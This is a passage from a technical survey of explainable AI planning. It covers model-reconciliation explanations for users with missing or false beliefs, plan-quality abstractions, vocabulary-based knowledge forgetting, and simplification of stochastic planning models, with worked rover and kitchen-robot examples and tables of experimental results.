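The system can't tell which of the first three users is asking, so it gives both facts that the least informed one needs, even though a user who knows about the bridge needs only one. If ten routes were blocked, a user who knew about nine would still have to hear about all ten.

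The earlier proof relied on the fact that none of the uncertain fluents the user knows, $P_H$, is among those that break the user's own foil, $B(\pi)$. This need not hold for every plan that fits a partial question. An explanation $E$ now has to ensure that

$$\text{for every } \pi \in Q \text{ that works in the simplest model},\quad (P_H \cup E) \cap B(\pi) \neq \emptyset$$

The user must believe that at least one of these plans would work, but may already know why the others fail. A system without access to that knowledge has to explain those failures anyway.

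The union rule also fails if the system treats the question as a single foil. Restoring only the bridge fluent or only the tunnel fluent does not settle the question, but restoring both does. The greedy algorithm from the previous section would therefore assign no value to either fluent. Sreedharan and colleagues instead use uniform-cost search, which tries sets of fluents in order of cost and doesn't need the rule.

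Their landmark step can also hide one of the two facts. There are two models one level above the full model, one without the tunnel fluent and one without the bridge fluent. Every plan in the first goes through the tunnel, so "the truck is in the tunnel" is a landmark, and the landmark in the second is "the truck is on the bridge". The instruction to move one level up doesn't determine which model to use. The top of the lattice would give a better landmark for this question, "on the bridge or in the tunnel", but the sentence would be more complicated.

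A more specific question can be answered with a shorter explanation. If the user asks why the truck can't take the tunnel, one fact is enough for everybody. The system could also give one fact and wait for an objection. Someone who already knew about the bridge would be satisfied as soon as they heard about the tunnel. This saves words only if the system starts with the right fact, and it leaves less informed users with a wrong idea if they don't ask again.

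The 2019 preprint includes an experiment that bears on how much not knowing the user's model affects the explanation in practice. For five problems in each of five domains, Sreedharan and colleagues simulated a user by deleting random fluents from the full model. They made each problem unsolvable by adding a constraint that banned one of its landmarks. They then compared the explanation for this known user with the one the system found when it knew only that the user's model was somewhere in a larger lattice.

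| Domain | Uncertain fluents, user unknown | Uncertain fluents, user known | Cost, user unknown | Cost, user known | Time, user unknown | Time, user known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 8 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.77 s | 0.53 s |
| Blocksworld | 4 | 2 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 8.14 s | 14.77 s |
| Satellite | 8 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8.59 s | 5.18 s |
| Depots | 5 | 3 | 13 | 12 | 20.23 s | 44.92 s |
| Rover | 10 | 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 365.29 s | 338.94 s |

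Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that conciseness "does not suffer when the user model is not known". This holds in four domains but not in Depots, where the average cost was 13 for the unknown user and 12 for the known one. They do not explain the difference, and the IJCAI version omits the comparison. An effect like the one with the bridge and the tunnel would make the cost higher for the unknown user, but we can't tell from the averages alone whether that happened here.

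The results suggest that the penalty for not knowing the user is often zero or small. But each problem had a single artificial obstacle, the banned landmark. The penalty arises when several independent facts block different ways of doing the task and the user knows some of them, so problems with many obstacles, only some of them known to the user, would be a harder test. Not knowing the user also added little time. In Blocksworld and Depots the system was faster, because it did more of its testing in simple models.

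### Alternatives that work but cost more

Sometimes the user's plan would work, but the system has found one with a lower cost. The system can't refute such a foil by pointing out a missing precondition, so it needs to explain why the foil would cost more than the user thinks.

This is simple if every action has a fixed cost that everybody knows. It becomes harder if the cost depends on the state, as when lifting a heavy block takes more effort than lifting a light one. In their 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues give each action $a$ a list $C_a$ of conditions and charges. The cost of running it in state $s$ is the sum of the charges whose conditions hold:

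$$C_a(s) = \sum_{\substack{\langle \varphi, c \rangle \in C_a \\ s \text{ satisfies } \varphi}} c, \qquad c \geq 0$$

A user whose model lacks a fluent can't tell some states apart. HELM assumes that this user expects an action to have the lowest cost it has in any of the states that look the same to them. So someone who has never thought about weight expects every lift to cost the same as lifting a light object.

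Restoring a fluent can therefore never lower a plan's apparent cost. It splits states that looked the same to the user into smaller groups, and the minimum cost in a smaller group is at least as high as in the larger group that contained it. This holds at every step of the plan, and so for the total. A foil that appears too costly in a simple model also appears too costly in every more detailed one.

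The system announces its plan and its true cost. A set of fluents now counts as an explanation if, after the system restores them, every foil either fails or costs more than the announced cost. The system can still prepare for the most abstract candidates and search the lattice as before.

Here, however, not knowing the user's expertise is a disadvantage even when the foil is complete. Suppose the system's plan costs 10. The user's foil seems to cost 6, but a heavy load adds 3 and hills add another 3, for a total of 12.

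| What the user takes into account | Expected cost of the foil | Compared with the system's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | Cheaper |
| Heavy load | 9 | Cheaper |
| Hills | 9 | Cheaper |
| Both | 12 | More expensive |

A user who already knows about the load needs only one more fact, the hills. The least informed user needs both, and the system can't tell these two people apart, because both of them would propose the foil. As with the bridge, the user's existing knowledge contributes to the explanation without refuting the foil by itself. (This example also follows from the definitions and is not in the paper.)

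Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the greedy algorithm loses its guarantee in this setting. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that adding a fluent to a larger set never refutes more new foils than adding it to a smaller one. The hills violate this condition because they refute nothing by themselves but refute the foil once the user knows about the load. At the start, no single fact refutes any foil, so computing the algorithm's cost per refuted foil would require dividing by zero.

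The greedy approach might still work in simple cases with a different measure. The system could score a fluent by how much of the gap between the two plans it closes, ignoring anything beyond what is needed. This score has diminishing returns if each charge depends on a single fluent, but can lose them if a charge depends on more than one, such as a charge that applies only to heavy loads on hills. Sreedharan and colleagues don't consider such a measure and use the slower search.

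They tested that search on four standard domains, which they modified so that costs depended on the state.

| Domain | What makes actions expensive | Average explanation size | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Stacking a block on an unsteady one | 4.4 | 8.3 s |
| Gripper | Picking up heavy balls, or a second ball with the same gripper | 5.4 | 7.4 s |
| Rover | Transmitting data from hilly places | 4.0 | 9.7 s |
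| Zenotravel | Flying between distant cities | 6.6 | 8.9 s |

In Blocksworld, the system correctly found that the concept of an unsteady block was enough to explain why the foils in one example were worse. The sizes in the table therefore probably count changes to the user's model, not separate concepts. The explanations are short and the times bearable, but each domain had only five problems, and the researchers wrote some of the foils by hand. They also didn't compare known with unknown users, so the experiment doesn't show how often the drawback in the example above would arise.

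### Removing details until the plans cost the same

HELM starts with a simple model and adds facts until the user's alternative looks worse. In *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024) instead start with the full model and remove details until the alternative is as good as the system's plan. The removed details explain why the alternative was worse.

In their main example, a driver can use either an ordinary truck or a refrigerated one to take meat to location b and cereals to location c. Unrefrigerated meat spoils after 22 minutes. Going to b first takes 35 minutes in total, while going to c first takes 25 but delivers the meat last. The best plan is to use the refrigerated truck and go to c first. The user asks for the ordinary truck instead, so the meat has to be delivered first and the new plan takes ten minutes longer.

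If the meat did not spoil, the ordinary truck could take the 25-minute route too. The program determines this by removing the spoilage event from the model and planning again with and without the user's constraint. It can also remove single preconditions, whole predicates, or the fixed durations of actions. These removals can be more selective than HELM's projection, which always removes a fluent from the whole model.

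Removing enough detail will make almost any two plans equal, so the program needs a way to tell good simplifications from bad ones. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, define two measures. Let $\pi$ be the original plan, $\pi^c$ the plan that obeys the user's constraint, and $M$ the cost of a plan. The subscript $\alpha$ marks the plans that the planner finds after simplification $\alpha$. Then

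$$\mathrm{Conv} = 1 - \frac{|M(\pi_\alpha) - M(\pi^c_\alpha)|}{|M(\pi) - M(\pi^c)|} \qquad \mathrm{Pert} = \frac{|M(\pi) - M(\pi_\alpha)|}{M(\pi)}$$

The degree of convergence, Conv, is 1 if the simplification closes the whole gap between the two plans. The degree of perturbation, Pert, is 0 if it doesn't change the original plan's cost. If the constraint makes the task impossible, the missing plan counts as having a very high cost. In the delivery example, the definitions give the following values.

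| Detail removed | Best plan with any truck | Best plan with the ordinary truck | Conv | Pert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 minutes | 35 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Meat spoils after 22 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 1 | 0 |
| Driving takes time | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | 1 | 1 |

The last simplification makes the plans equal by eliminating the original problem. Krarup and colleagues call a simplification suitable if Conv is 1, and optimal if Pert is also 0. They based this preference on their study of how people explain such differences.

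Good scores don't guarantee a sensible explanation. In the 2024 experiments, the first optimal simplification found for the delivery problem removed the requirement that produce be in a truck. The refrigerated truck could then keep the meat cold from the depot while the ordinary truck drove it around. This plan takes 25 minutes, but no one would accept the missing requirement as the reason for the difference. Of the 585 combinations the program tried on this problem, 489 made the plans equal in cost or nearly so. For an impossible rover task, the program took almost three hours to find its first suitable combination.

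The 2026 search is more selective, ignoring the order in which simplifications are combined and skipping any combination that contains a smaller suitable one. It also stops adding to a combination once the two plans have the same cost, because removing more detail could only distort the original problem further. (The printed pseudocode continues from some of these combinations, which contradicts the text and is presumably a mistake.) Finally, it discards simplifications that add new actions to the plan.

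Krarup and colleagues compared a plain breadth-first search that includes these improvements with three ways of deciding which combination to try next. They used two planners and 42 problem instances, with a limit of two hours or 2,000 combinations.

| What the search tries first | Time to first suitable | Time to first optimal | Suitable found, on average | Optimal found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
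| Smallest combinations | 323 s | 429 s | 6 | 6 |
| Smallest gap between the two plans | 232 s | 339 s | 8 | 8 |
| Smallest change in the original plan's cost | 252 s | 356 s | 8 | 7 |
| Fewest changes to the original plan's actions | 218 s | 327 s | 6 | 6 |

Comparing the plans' actions finds an explanation about a third sooner than the plain search, but it still takes more than three and a half minutes, which is too slow for a conversation. Most of that time goes into solving planning problems, so a better search order can save only a limited amount of it. The constraints were also random, and many made the task impossible in ways a user would be unlikely to ask for.

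Because this method has no model of the user, it gives experts and novices the same answers. These answers can also be shorter than HELM's. Suppose the heavy load and hills that raise the foil's true cost to 12 don't affect the system's plan, which costs 10. Removing the load lowers the foil's cost to 9. The foil is then the best plan with or without the user's constraint, so Conv is 1 and Pert is only 0.1. The program can stop there and report the load as the reason the foil is worse. Removing the hills instead would have worked equally well. A user who already knew about the load might therefore be told only about the load, and would still think that the foil costs 9.

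## Explaining to users with false beliefs or a different vocabulary

In a petrol car, driving charges the battery. A user who assumes the rover works the same way might know that sampling needs a charge above 75% and still suggest driving straight to the rock, expecting the drive to provide the charge. The novice, who has never thought about the battery, offers the same foil, but this user understands most of how the battery works and is wrong about one effect. Deleting fluents from the rover's model never adds an effect, so no lattice contains this user's model.

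Sreedharan and colleagues expect such mistakes to be common, and in their 2021 paper they adapt HELM to handle them. The adapted method can be used without knowing what the mistakes are. It assumes only that the user thinks in terms of some or all of the rover's fluents. The user can be wrong about the preconditions and effects of actions, the initial state, and the goal.

The system first assumes that the user may lack or misunderstand any fluent in its model, including those the designer would normally expect everyone to know. The top of the lattice is then an empty model, in which every plan works. As before, the system searches for the minimum-cost set of fluents that makes the foil fail, then tells the user everything about those fluents.

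For the user who thinks like a car driver, the search picks the 75% threshold. In the simple version of the example, without solar charging, the correction looks like this.

| Detail about the 75% threshold | What the user believes | What the rover tells them |
|---|---|---|
| Charge at the start | Below it | Below it |
| Effect of driving | Raises the charge above it | None |
| Needed for sampling | Yes | Yes |
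| Charge after sampling | Below it | Below it |
| Effect of a reset at the lander | Raises the charge above it | Raises the charge above it |

The user can now follow the charge through the foil. It starts too low, the drive leaves it too low, and sampling cannot run.

For users who only lack facts, HELM lists the places where a fluent appears in the model. That list is not enough for the user in the second row, who believes that driving charges the battery. Driving is not on the list, but every statement on the list is compatible with that belief. The rover also can't correct the belief directly, because it doesn't know that the user holds it. So the message has to make clear that the list is complete, for example by saying that only a reset at the lander raises the charge above 75%. Sreedharan and colleagues write that the user should understand each explained fluent correctly after the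 message, which is true only if the message also rules out effects that the user may have imagined.

### Why the user's other mistakes do no harm

Each fluent acts independently of the others, so a user who is right about every detail of a fluent that breaks the foil will find the same failure the rover found, even if they wrongly believe that the rover has three stores or that the lander is somewhere else. Such beliefs can make the foil fail in other ways too, but they cannot remove the failure that the rover explained.

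Sreedharan and colleagues make the same argument with projections. Let $E$ be the set of explained fluents, $\mathcal{M}_H + E$ the user's model after the correction, and $\mathcal{M}_\emptyset$ the empty model. Deleting every fluent outside $E$ from the user's corrected model removes all the remaining mistakes, and leaves exactly what the system gets by restoring $E$ in the empty model:

$$f_{P \setminus E}(\mathcal{M}_H + E) = \gamma_E(\mathcal{M}_\emptyset)$$

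The system chose $E$ so that the foil fails in the model on the right. By Theorem 1, any plan that works in a model also works in its projections, so the foil cannot work in $\mathcal{M}_H + E$.

The explanation also still uses as few fluents as possible, although the paper doesn't say so. A user who understood every detail of a foil-breaking fluent would not have proposed the foil, so each such fluent is either new to them or one they partly misunderstand. Correcting any other fluent would not refute the foil. Even a system that knew the user's model would therefore need at least as many fluents if it had to explain each one whole.

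### The price of assuming that anything may be wrong

A system that had access to the user's model and could correct single details would do much better, because it would tell the car driver only that driving doesn't charge the battery. HELM gives all five details, though the user already knew four of them. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that this can make its messages much larger than those of ordinary model reconciliation.

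The system may also choose the wrong fluent to explain. Suppose a foil fails on two fluents. The user is wrong about one of the first fluent's five details and knows none of the second's three. Correcting the one wrong detail would be quickest, but the system counts five changes for the first fluent and three for the second, so it explains the second.

The foil also reveals less about the user's level of understanding. Under the original assumption, only someone with no concept of the 75% threshold could suggest driving directly to the rock. If users can hold false beliefs, the suggestion could equally come from an engineer with one wrong idea about the motors. Sreedharan and colleagues accept that foils no longer identify the user's level of understanding accurately. A foil still shows that the user's knowledge of each fluent that breaks it is missing something or wrong, which is enough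 for the search to work.

In return, the designer no longer has to guess which fluents users lack. Suppose a user thinks the rover is already at the rock with a full battery and suggests sampling at once. If the designer assumed that everyone knows where the rover is, no model in the lattice fits this user. If the lattice includes every fluent, the rover can explain its location.

Sreedharan and colleagues did not test this version separately, because it reduces to a search on a complete lattice, which they had already tested. But the lattices in those tests covered only half of each domain's predicates. Including the other half would increase the rover lattice from 4,096 models to nearly 17 million. The search does not have to build them all, but it was already slow on the smaller lattice.

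### When the rover's own plan looks broken

Users who only lack facts always see the rover's plan as valid, but a user with false beliefs may not. For example, someone who thinks driving drains the battery below 75% will expect the rover to reset at the lander, drive to the rock, and arrive unable to sample.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* suggests letting such users ask about the particular steps they think will fail. Sreedharan and colleagues describe how to answer a question like "How can the rover sample when its battery is too low?" Since the user has named a fluent, the system doesn't have to search for one, and it explains that fluent in full. In this example, the user learns that driving doesn't change the battery's charge.

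Defending a plan is harder than refuting one, though. A single fluent is enough to make a foil fail, but the rover's plan looks valid only if the user sees no problem with any of the fluents involved. Someone with several false beliefs may need to ask several questions. HELM's explanation is complete once the foils fail, so a user could still think that neither the foils nor the rover's plan would work.

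### Where the corrections fail

The method does not work when one fluent's value depends on another. Suppose sampling drains the battery only in cold weather, it is cold today, and a user suggests taking two samples on one charge. If the rover deletes "it is cold" from its model, the drain becomes an effect that always happens, and the foil fails because of the battery threshold alone. So the rover explains the threshold and says that sampling drains the battery in the cold. A user who thinks it is warm will accept this explanation and still expect the foil to work. Sreedharan and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only models without such conditional effects.

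They also exclude users whose models contain fluents that the rover's model lacks. This seems stricter than necessary for refuting foils, because an extra fluent in the user's model can only give the foil another way to fail. An extra action is a real obstacle, though. If the user suggests switching to a spare battery and the rover's model has no such action, the system cannot run the foil. Extra fluents also cause trouble when the system explains the rover's own plan. Someone who believes that the wheels need greasing before each drive will object to a missing step, and the rover's model lacks the fluent that the system would need to answer the objection.

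Sometimes the robot is wrong. Besch and colleagues point out that assistive robots keep a changing record of the world, which can differ from what the person believes. If someone has just moved an apple and the robot's record still has the old location, a robot that tells them everything it has recorded about where the apple is will pass on the mistake. HELM treats the system's model as correct and has no way to learn from the user.

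Finally, the car driver may not believe the rover's explanation. In an experiment in *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024), 60 people read explanations and described how they would revise their information in response. The researchers told participants that the explanations were trustworthy so that they would not discard them. This is reasonable in a study of belief revision, but a rover's users may not accept the same assurance.

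Vasileiou's dissertation, *Explainable Decision-Making* (2025), proposes a dialogue for people who remain unconvinced. Each side gives arguments, each made up of a claim and a minimal, consistent set of premises that proves it. The other side can reply with an argument whose premises contradict the first argument's premises. The car driver might argue that the wheels turn a generator, that generators charge batteries, and that driving therefore charges the battery. If the rover's knowledge includes the fact that its wheels have no generator, it can attack the first premise. A list of facts about the charge would never mention that premise. The goal of the dialogue is understanding, and it can succeed even if the user still disagrees.

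### Explaining without the unfamiliar word

A user who trusts the rover may still not understand its words. HELM answers the novice by restoring a missing fluent, which in practice means teaching them a new concept. In *PLEASE*, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2023) instead try to express the explanation in words the user already knows. Their system needs a list of these words and can also use a partial model of the user's beliefs. That model may be empty or contain mistakes.

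They work in propositional logic, so both the system's knowledge and the user's are sets of statements. Let $KB_a$ be the system's set, $KB_h$ the user's, and $\varphi$ the conclusion to explain, which follows from the first set but not the second. An explanation consists of statements $\varepsilon^+$ for the user to add and statements $\varepsilon^-$ for the user to give up, such that the conclusion follows from what remains:

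$$(KB_h \cup \varepsilon^+) \setminus \varepsilon^- \models \varphi$$

Programs for finding such explanations already existed. Vasileiou and Yeoh add a second stage, which rewrites $\varepsilon^+$ by an operation called knowledge forgetting. Their illustration uses abstract letters, but the novice's foil works just as well. Let $r$ mean that the rover has reset at the lander, $b$ that its battery is above 75%, and $s$ that it can sample the rock. A simplified explanation of why the rover cannot sample has three statements:

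- The rover has not reset: $\neg r$.
- Without a reset, the battery is not above 75%: $r \vee \neg b$.
- Without a battery above 75%, the rover cannot sample: $b \vee \neg s$.

Suppose the user knows the words for resets and sampling but not for battery levels. To forget $b$, the system combines each statement that contains $b$ with each one that contains $\neg b$, and drops $b$ from the result. Here this gives $r \vee \neg s$. The system then discards the original statements that contain $b$ or $\neg b$ and keeps the rest. The user hears that the rover hasn't reset and can't sample without a reset.

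In general, forgetting a term $\lambda$ gives

$$F(KB, \lambda) = KB_{\downarrow\lambda} \cup \mathrm{Res}(KB_{\uparrow\lambda}, \lambda)$$

where $KB_{\downarrow\lambda}$ contains the statements without $\lambda$, $KB_{\uparrow\lambda}$ those with it, and $\mathrm{Res}$ all the combinations. Forgetting never loses a conclusion that doesn't mention $\lambda$. To see why, take any situation in which all the statements in $F(KB, \lambda)$ are true. Some choice of true or false for $\lambda$ must make all the original statements true as well. Otherwise one of them, $A \vee \lambda$, would fail when $\lambda$ is false, and another, $B \vee \neg\lambda$, would fail when $\lambda$ is true. Both $A$ and $B$ would then be false, but $A \vee B$ is one of the combinations, so it has to be true. The conclusion followed from the original statements, so it holds here too, and since it doesn't mention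 $\lambda$, the choice made no difference to it.

If HELM's projection deletes the battery threshold from the planning model, sampling loses its charge requirement without a replacement, so the novice's foil works again. Forgetting instead carries the requirement over to the reset and can therefore refute the foil for someone who never learns how the battery is involved.

The whole algorithm works as follows:

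1. Find an explanation with an existing solver.
2. List the terms in $\varepsilon^+$ that appear neither in the user's vocabulary nor in the conclusion.
3. Forget some of these terms, and count the statements in the result together with those in $\varepsilon^-$.
4. Return the result if the count is within the user's limit. Otherwise, forget other terms, and if no choice works, ask the solver for another explanation.

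The system stops forgetting terms once the explanation is short enough, because it could otherwise forget too much. If the user didn't know about resets either, forgetting $r$ as well would leave only the statement that the rover cannot sample, which is the conclusion itself. But the explanation can then still contain words the user doesn't know. With a limit of three statements, the original explanation is already short enough, so the user may still hear about the battery.

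The number of statements is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. If a term appears in three statements and its negation in three others, forgetting the term can replace these six statements with nine. Forgetting also cannot introduce a simpler word that covers several technical ones, as "reachable" did for the grocery robot. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) describes inventing new predicates as a common way to streamline a set of rules.

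### Trucks and airplanes

Vasileiou and Yeoh motivate the method with an example about a delivery company. The user knows about the trucks, the locations and how trucks move, but not about the company's airplanes. The system has to explain why truck 1 can't drive from location 1 to both location 2 and location 3 at the same time.

In the system's logic, the reason is a rule that only one action can happen at each step $t$. The rule covers every pair of actions:

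$$\bigwedge_{a \neq a'} (\neg a_t \vee \neg a'_t)$$

Two truck moves and two flights make six pairs. Forgetting the first flight removes the three pairs that mention it, and forgetting the second removes two more, which leaves only the pair of truck moves. No new statements appear, because no statement in the rule asserts that a flight happens and so there is nothing to combine. In a company with 100 possible actions, forgetting all but two would cut 4,950 pairs to one.

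The remaining statement, that the truck can't make both moves, is what the system had to explain, so the explanation is circular. It's also doubtful that forgetting makes the explanation shorter. Vasileiou and Yeoh say that earlier methods would give the user the whole rule, but they assume that each knowledge base consists of separate clauses, and each pair of moves is its own clause. A solver looking for the smallest set of clauses would pick that one pair without forgetting anything.

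Forgetting changes more when the delivery uses an airplane. Suppose a truck has brought a package to the first airport, every package there goes onto an airplane, the airplane takes it to the second airport, and a truck takes it on to the customer. If the system forgets the airplane, the two middle statements become "packages at the first airport reach the second". This is a good simplification for someone checking that the customer gets the package, but it is useless to someone who asked how a company with trucks delivers across an ocean, because it leaves out the airplane, which answers their question.

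### What the computer experiments found

Vasileiou and Yeoh tested the method on three problems from each of four standard planning domains, and had it explain why a plan was optimal. They simulated users who knew little by removing 80% of the actions from the system's knowledge and 80% of the preconditions and effects of the remaining actions. They then extended the vocabulary, where necessary, to 40% of the system's terms, and set the limit at 80% of the length of the shortest explanation. These are the results for the problem with the longest plan in each domain.

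| Domain | Statements in the shortest explanation | Statements after forgetting | Terms forgotten | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 59 | 46 | 25 | 37 s |
| Logistics | 13 | 10 | 3 | 26 s |
| Purchasing | 85 | 68 | 17 | 145 s |
| Depots | 26 | 21 | 5 | 184 s |

The explanations are about a fifth shorter, mostly because the researchers set a limit on their length. When they raised the limit for the purchasing problem from 60% to 90% of the original length, the explanation grew from 51 statements to 76, almost exactly matching the limit. The experiments therefore show that forgetting can usually reach a target length, but not that a list of 68 statements is easier to understand than one of 85.

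Vasileiou and Yeoh report that users with larger vocabularies got longer explanations with fewer forgotten terms, but the trend is weak. As the vocabulary grew from 20% to 80% of the terms, the purchasing explanation shrank from 68 statements to 67, and the Depots explanation stayed at 21.

The partial user model had a much larger effect. In the Depots problem, a user missing 20% of the system's knowledge needed 11 statements before forgetting, and the system took 2.5 seconds. A user missing 80% needed 26 statements, and the system took three minutes. Nearly all of this time went into finding the original explanation. The method can therefore be slowest when it has the least information about the user.

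### Which list is easier to get for a stranger

HELM needs a list of fluents that its users may lack, while Vasileiou and Yeoh's method needs a list of terms that one particular user knows. A designer can write HELM's list before anybody asks a question and, when in doubt, include every fluent. Vasileiou and Yeoh expect the user to supply the vocabulary, and their method has no equally safe default. The system will never forget a listed term, even if the user doesn't know it, and it may forget an unlisted term that the user would have understood.

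When a stranger asks one question and leaves, HELM's list is easier to get. A regular user could tick off familiar words in a minute or two, which would give the system information that a foil can't. HELM gives everyone who raises the same foil the same answer, whereas a system that uses vocabulary can give different answers to an engineer who knows about battery levels and a mission controller who doesn't.

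Vasileiou and Yeoh treat vocabulary size as a sign of expertise, since experts generally know more of a task's terms. The sign is rough because, as they acknowledge, people can know a word like "move" from everyday speech without knowing how it bears on the task. The car driver also knows the word "battery".

The two lists could also be used together. HELM could choose the fluents and assign lower costs to those the user has words for, so that it picks familiar concepts first when several facts would refute the foil. No published system seems to do this.

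Later work by Vasileiou and Yeoh has mostly moved away from abstraction. Vasileiou's 2025 dissertation presents the vocabulary method again and leaves updating the vocabulary during a conversation to future work. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) instead uses probabilities to represent uncertainty about the user. In the dissertation's account, each statement the user might believe has a weight, which is more informative than a list of words but harder to obtain when the user is a stranger.

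Language models may offer an easier way to find familiar words. "Can LLMs Explain Plans Well?", by Hopkins, Vasileiou and Sreedharan, is on the programme of *HAXP*, a 2026 ICAPS workshop on explainable planning. Vasileiou's dissertation already describes a course-scheduling system that combines formal logic with a language model, which puts the explanations into ordinary language. Similarly, in HELM, the lattice search could choose the fluent, guaranteeing that the fact refutes the foil, and a language model could explain "battery above 75%" in terms the user knows.

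## Simplifying the model for users who cannot follow the full reasoning

A chess beginner may know every rule that a grandmaster knows and still miss a checkmate in three moves. Someone who questions a robot's plan can similarly know all the relevant facts but not see what follows from them. The inferential gap is the difference between what the system can work out from a model and what the user can.

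In 2021, Sreedharan and colleagues wrote that HELM's abstract models capture a user's limited computational ability as well as their limited information. Restoring only a few fluents gives the user less to think about, but HELM chooses fluents by how much there is to say about them and does not measure how hard the resulting model is to reason with. In *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (2025), Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati proposed a framework that directly addresses the inferential gap. It looks for the simplest version of the system's own model that still gives the same answer to the user's question, without trying to match what the user knows.

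The running example is a kitchen robot. A user asks it to bake a cake, and it replies that it can't. Its planner considered the recipe, the movements of its arm and the chance that something slips, and found no way to do the job. The reason is simple. The robot has no whisk, so it can't make batter. A user probably wouldn't find this in a record of the planner's search.

### When actions can go wrong

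In the rover examples, an action that can run always has the same effects. The kitchen robot's actions are less reliable. Mixing produces plain batter half the time, batter with bubbles a quarter of the time, and no batter otherwise. Planning with such actions is called stochastic planning, and the framework describes it with a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the probability and cost of every possible result of an action.

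A fixed list of actions is no longer enough, because the robot may have to mix again if the first attempt fails. The robot needs a policy, a rule that chooses an action for each state. A policy $\pi$ that starts in state $I$ has a probability $P_\pi(I)$ of reaching the goal and an expected total cost $J_\pi(I)$. The framework compares policies first by probability and then by cost, and assumes that costs are never negative.

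These numbers replace HELM's check of running a foil once. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time may fail on its first run and work on the next, so a single run shows little about how well it works. The user may also be wrong about how likely something is, and restoring a missing fluent does not necessarily correct that.

### Turning the question into a limit

The framework first converts the question into an explanatory criterion, a limit on cost or probability that any better alternative would have to break. In the cake example, the criterion is that no policy has any chance of reaching the goal, so a single policy with even a small chance of success would prove the robot wrong.

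Let $J^*(I)$ be the lowest expected cost of any policy and $P^*(I)$ the highest probability of success. Sreedharan and colleagues reduce all contrastive questions in this setting to three criteria.

| Example of a question | What the system has to establish |
|---|---|
| Why can't you do it in less than an hour? | $J^*(I) \geq X$, where $X$ is one hour |
| Why can't you do it at all? | $P^*(I) = 0$ |
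| Why can't you be more than 75% sure of success? | $P^*(I) \leq X$, where $X$ is 0.75 |

If the user asks about the cost or reliability of the system's own policy, as in the first and last rows, the threshold comes from the question. If the user proposes an alternative, the threshold is what the system's policy achieves. The question in the middle row is the same as the one in the last row with $X$ set to 0, but the researchers treat it separately because non-experts are more likely to ask it and because more kinds of simplification can answer it.

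### Measuring effort

To compare simplified models, the framework uses a function $\mathrm{Comp}_H(\mathcal{M}, \kappa)$. This is the time a person would need to establish that criterion $\kappa$ holds in model $\mathcal{M}$, or infinity if they never could. An inferential gap exists when the person's time differs from the system's, and the interesting case is the one where the person needs longer. A transformation $T$ counts as simplifying if

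$$\mathrm{Comp}_H(T(\mathcal{M}), \kappa) < \mathrm{Comp}_H(\mathcal{M}, \kappa)$$

Nobody knows what this function looks like for a real person. Sreedharan and colleagues considered using psychological models of limited reasoning or learning the function from data, but knew of no existing method for either. They instead used measures that a computer can calculate, mainly the time an automated solver takes to check the criterion. Other options are the length of the model's description and the length of the most likely run. They also proposed ordering the transformations by how much each one helps people, and ran a study with participants partly to find that order.

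Solver time could be a poor guide to how hard a model is for users to follow. According to *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), people first choose a simplified version of a task and then plan within it. In chess, for example, they may consider only part of the board. A skilled user might therefore ignore a hundred irrelevant facts that a solver has to process. A beginner may not know which facts to ignore, so the same model could be much harder for them.

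### Four ways to simplify

The framework has four classes of transformation.

| Class | What it does | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Deletes fluents | Forget whether the batter has bubbles |
| Determinization | Lets the robot choose the outcome of each action | Mixing produces batter whenever the robot wants it to |
| Decomposition | Replaces the goal with a landmark | Ask only for batter, which any cake requires |
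| Local approximation | Keeps only the relevant part of the model | Leave out an industrial mixer found only in cake factories |

Projection works as it does in HELM, with an extra rule for probabilistic outcomes. If deleting a fluent makes two outcomes identical, the system adds their probabilities and keeps the lower cost. For example, after the fluent for bubbles is deleted, mixing has a $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{3}{4}$ chance of producing batter.

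Determinization turns each outcome into a separate action that always succeeds. For example, one version of mixing always gives plain batter and another always gives bubbly batter. The planner will choose whichever version its plan requires.

For local approximation, the system works out which actions the robot could ever take and which facts could ever become true. It assumes that actions never make a fact false, and keeps adding the actions that become possible and the facts they produce. It then deletes everything else from the model, such as the industrial mixer, which the robot can't use because it can never be in a cake factory.

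### Keeping the simplified model honest

A model can be easy to understand and have nothing to do with the kitchen. To rule this out, the framework requires transformations to be universally sound, which means that every criterion that holds in the simplified model also holds in the original. The four classes are meant to achieve this by making the task look at least as easy as it really is:

$$J^*_{T(\mathcal{M})}(I) \leq J^*_{\mathcal{M}}(I) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P^*_{T(\mathcal{M})}(I) \geq P^*_{\mathcal{M}}(I)$$

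If even the easier version takes an hour, the real task takes at least an hour. Deleting fluents removes requirements, and determinization gives the robot perfect luck. Every route to the cake passes through the batter, so reaching the batter can't be harder than reaching the cake. (The printed definition of decomposition has the probability inequality backwards, although the proof has it the right way round.)

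The definition is weaker when the task is impossible. Suppose a cake could not be made because the kitchen had no whisk, and a transformation falsely marked the oven as broken. The chance of success would be zero in both models, so the false model would satisfy the definition while giving the user the wrong reason for the failure. Requiring a transformation to be sound for every model protects against this, and Sreedharan and colleagues try to prove that their four transformations are. Breaking the oven would fail that test because it would wrongly rule out a cake in a kitchen that had a whisk.

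Their proof for local approximation has a gap. It assumes that the system deletes only what the robot can never reach, but elsewhere they write that the system stops adding actions as soon as the goal appears. For example, a robot might be able to mix batter by hand in 30 minutes, or spend one minute plugging in an electric mixer and five using it. Hand mixing gives batter after one action, so the system stops before adding the action of running the electric mixer. The simplified model then implies that batter takes at least 30 minutes, when the robot can make it in six. The system can avoid this by continuing until nothing new appears.

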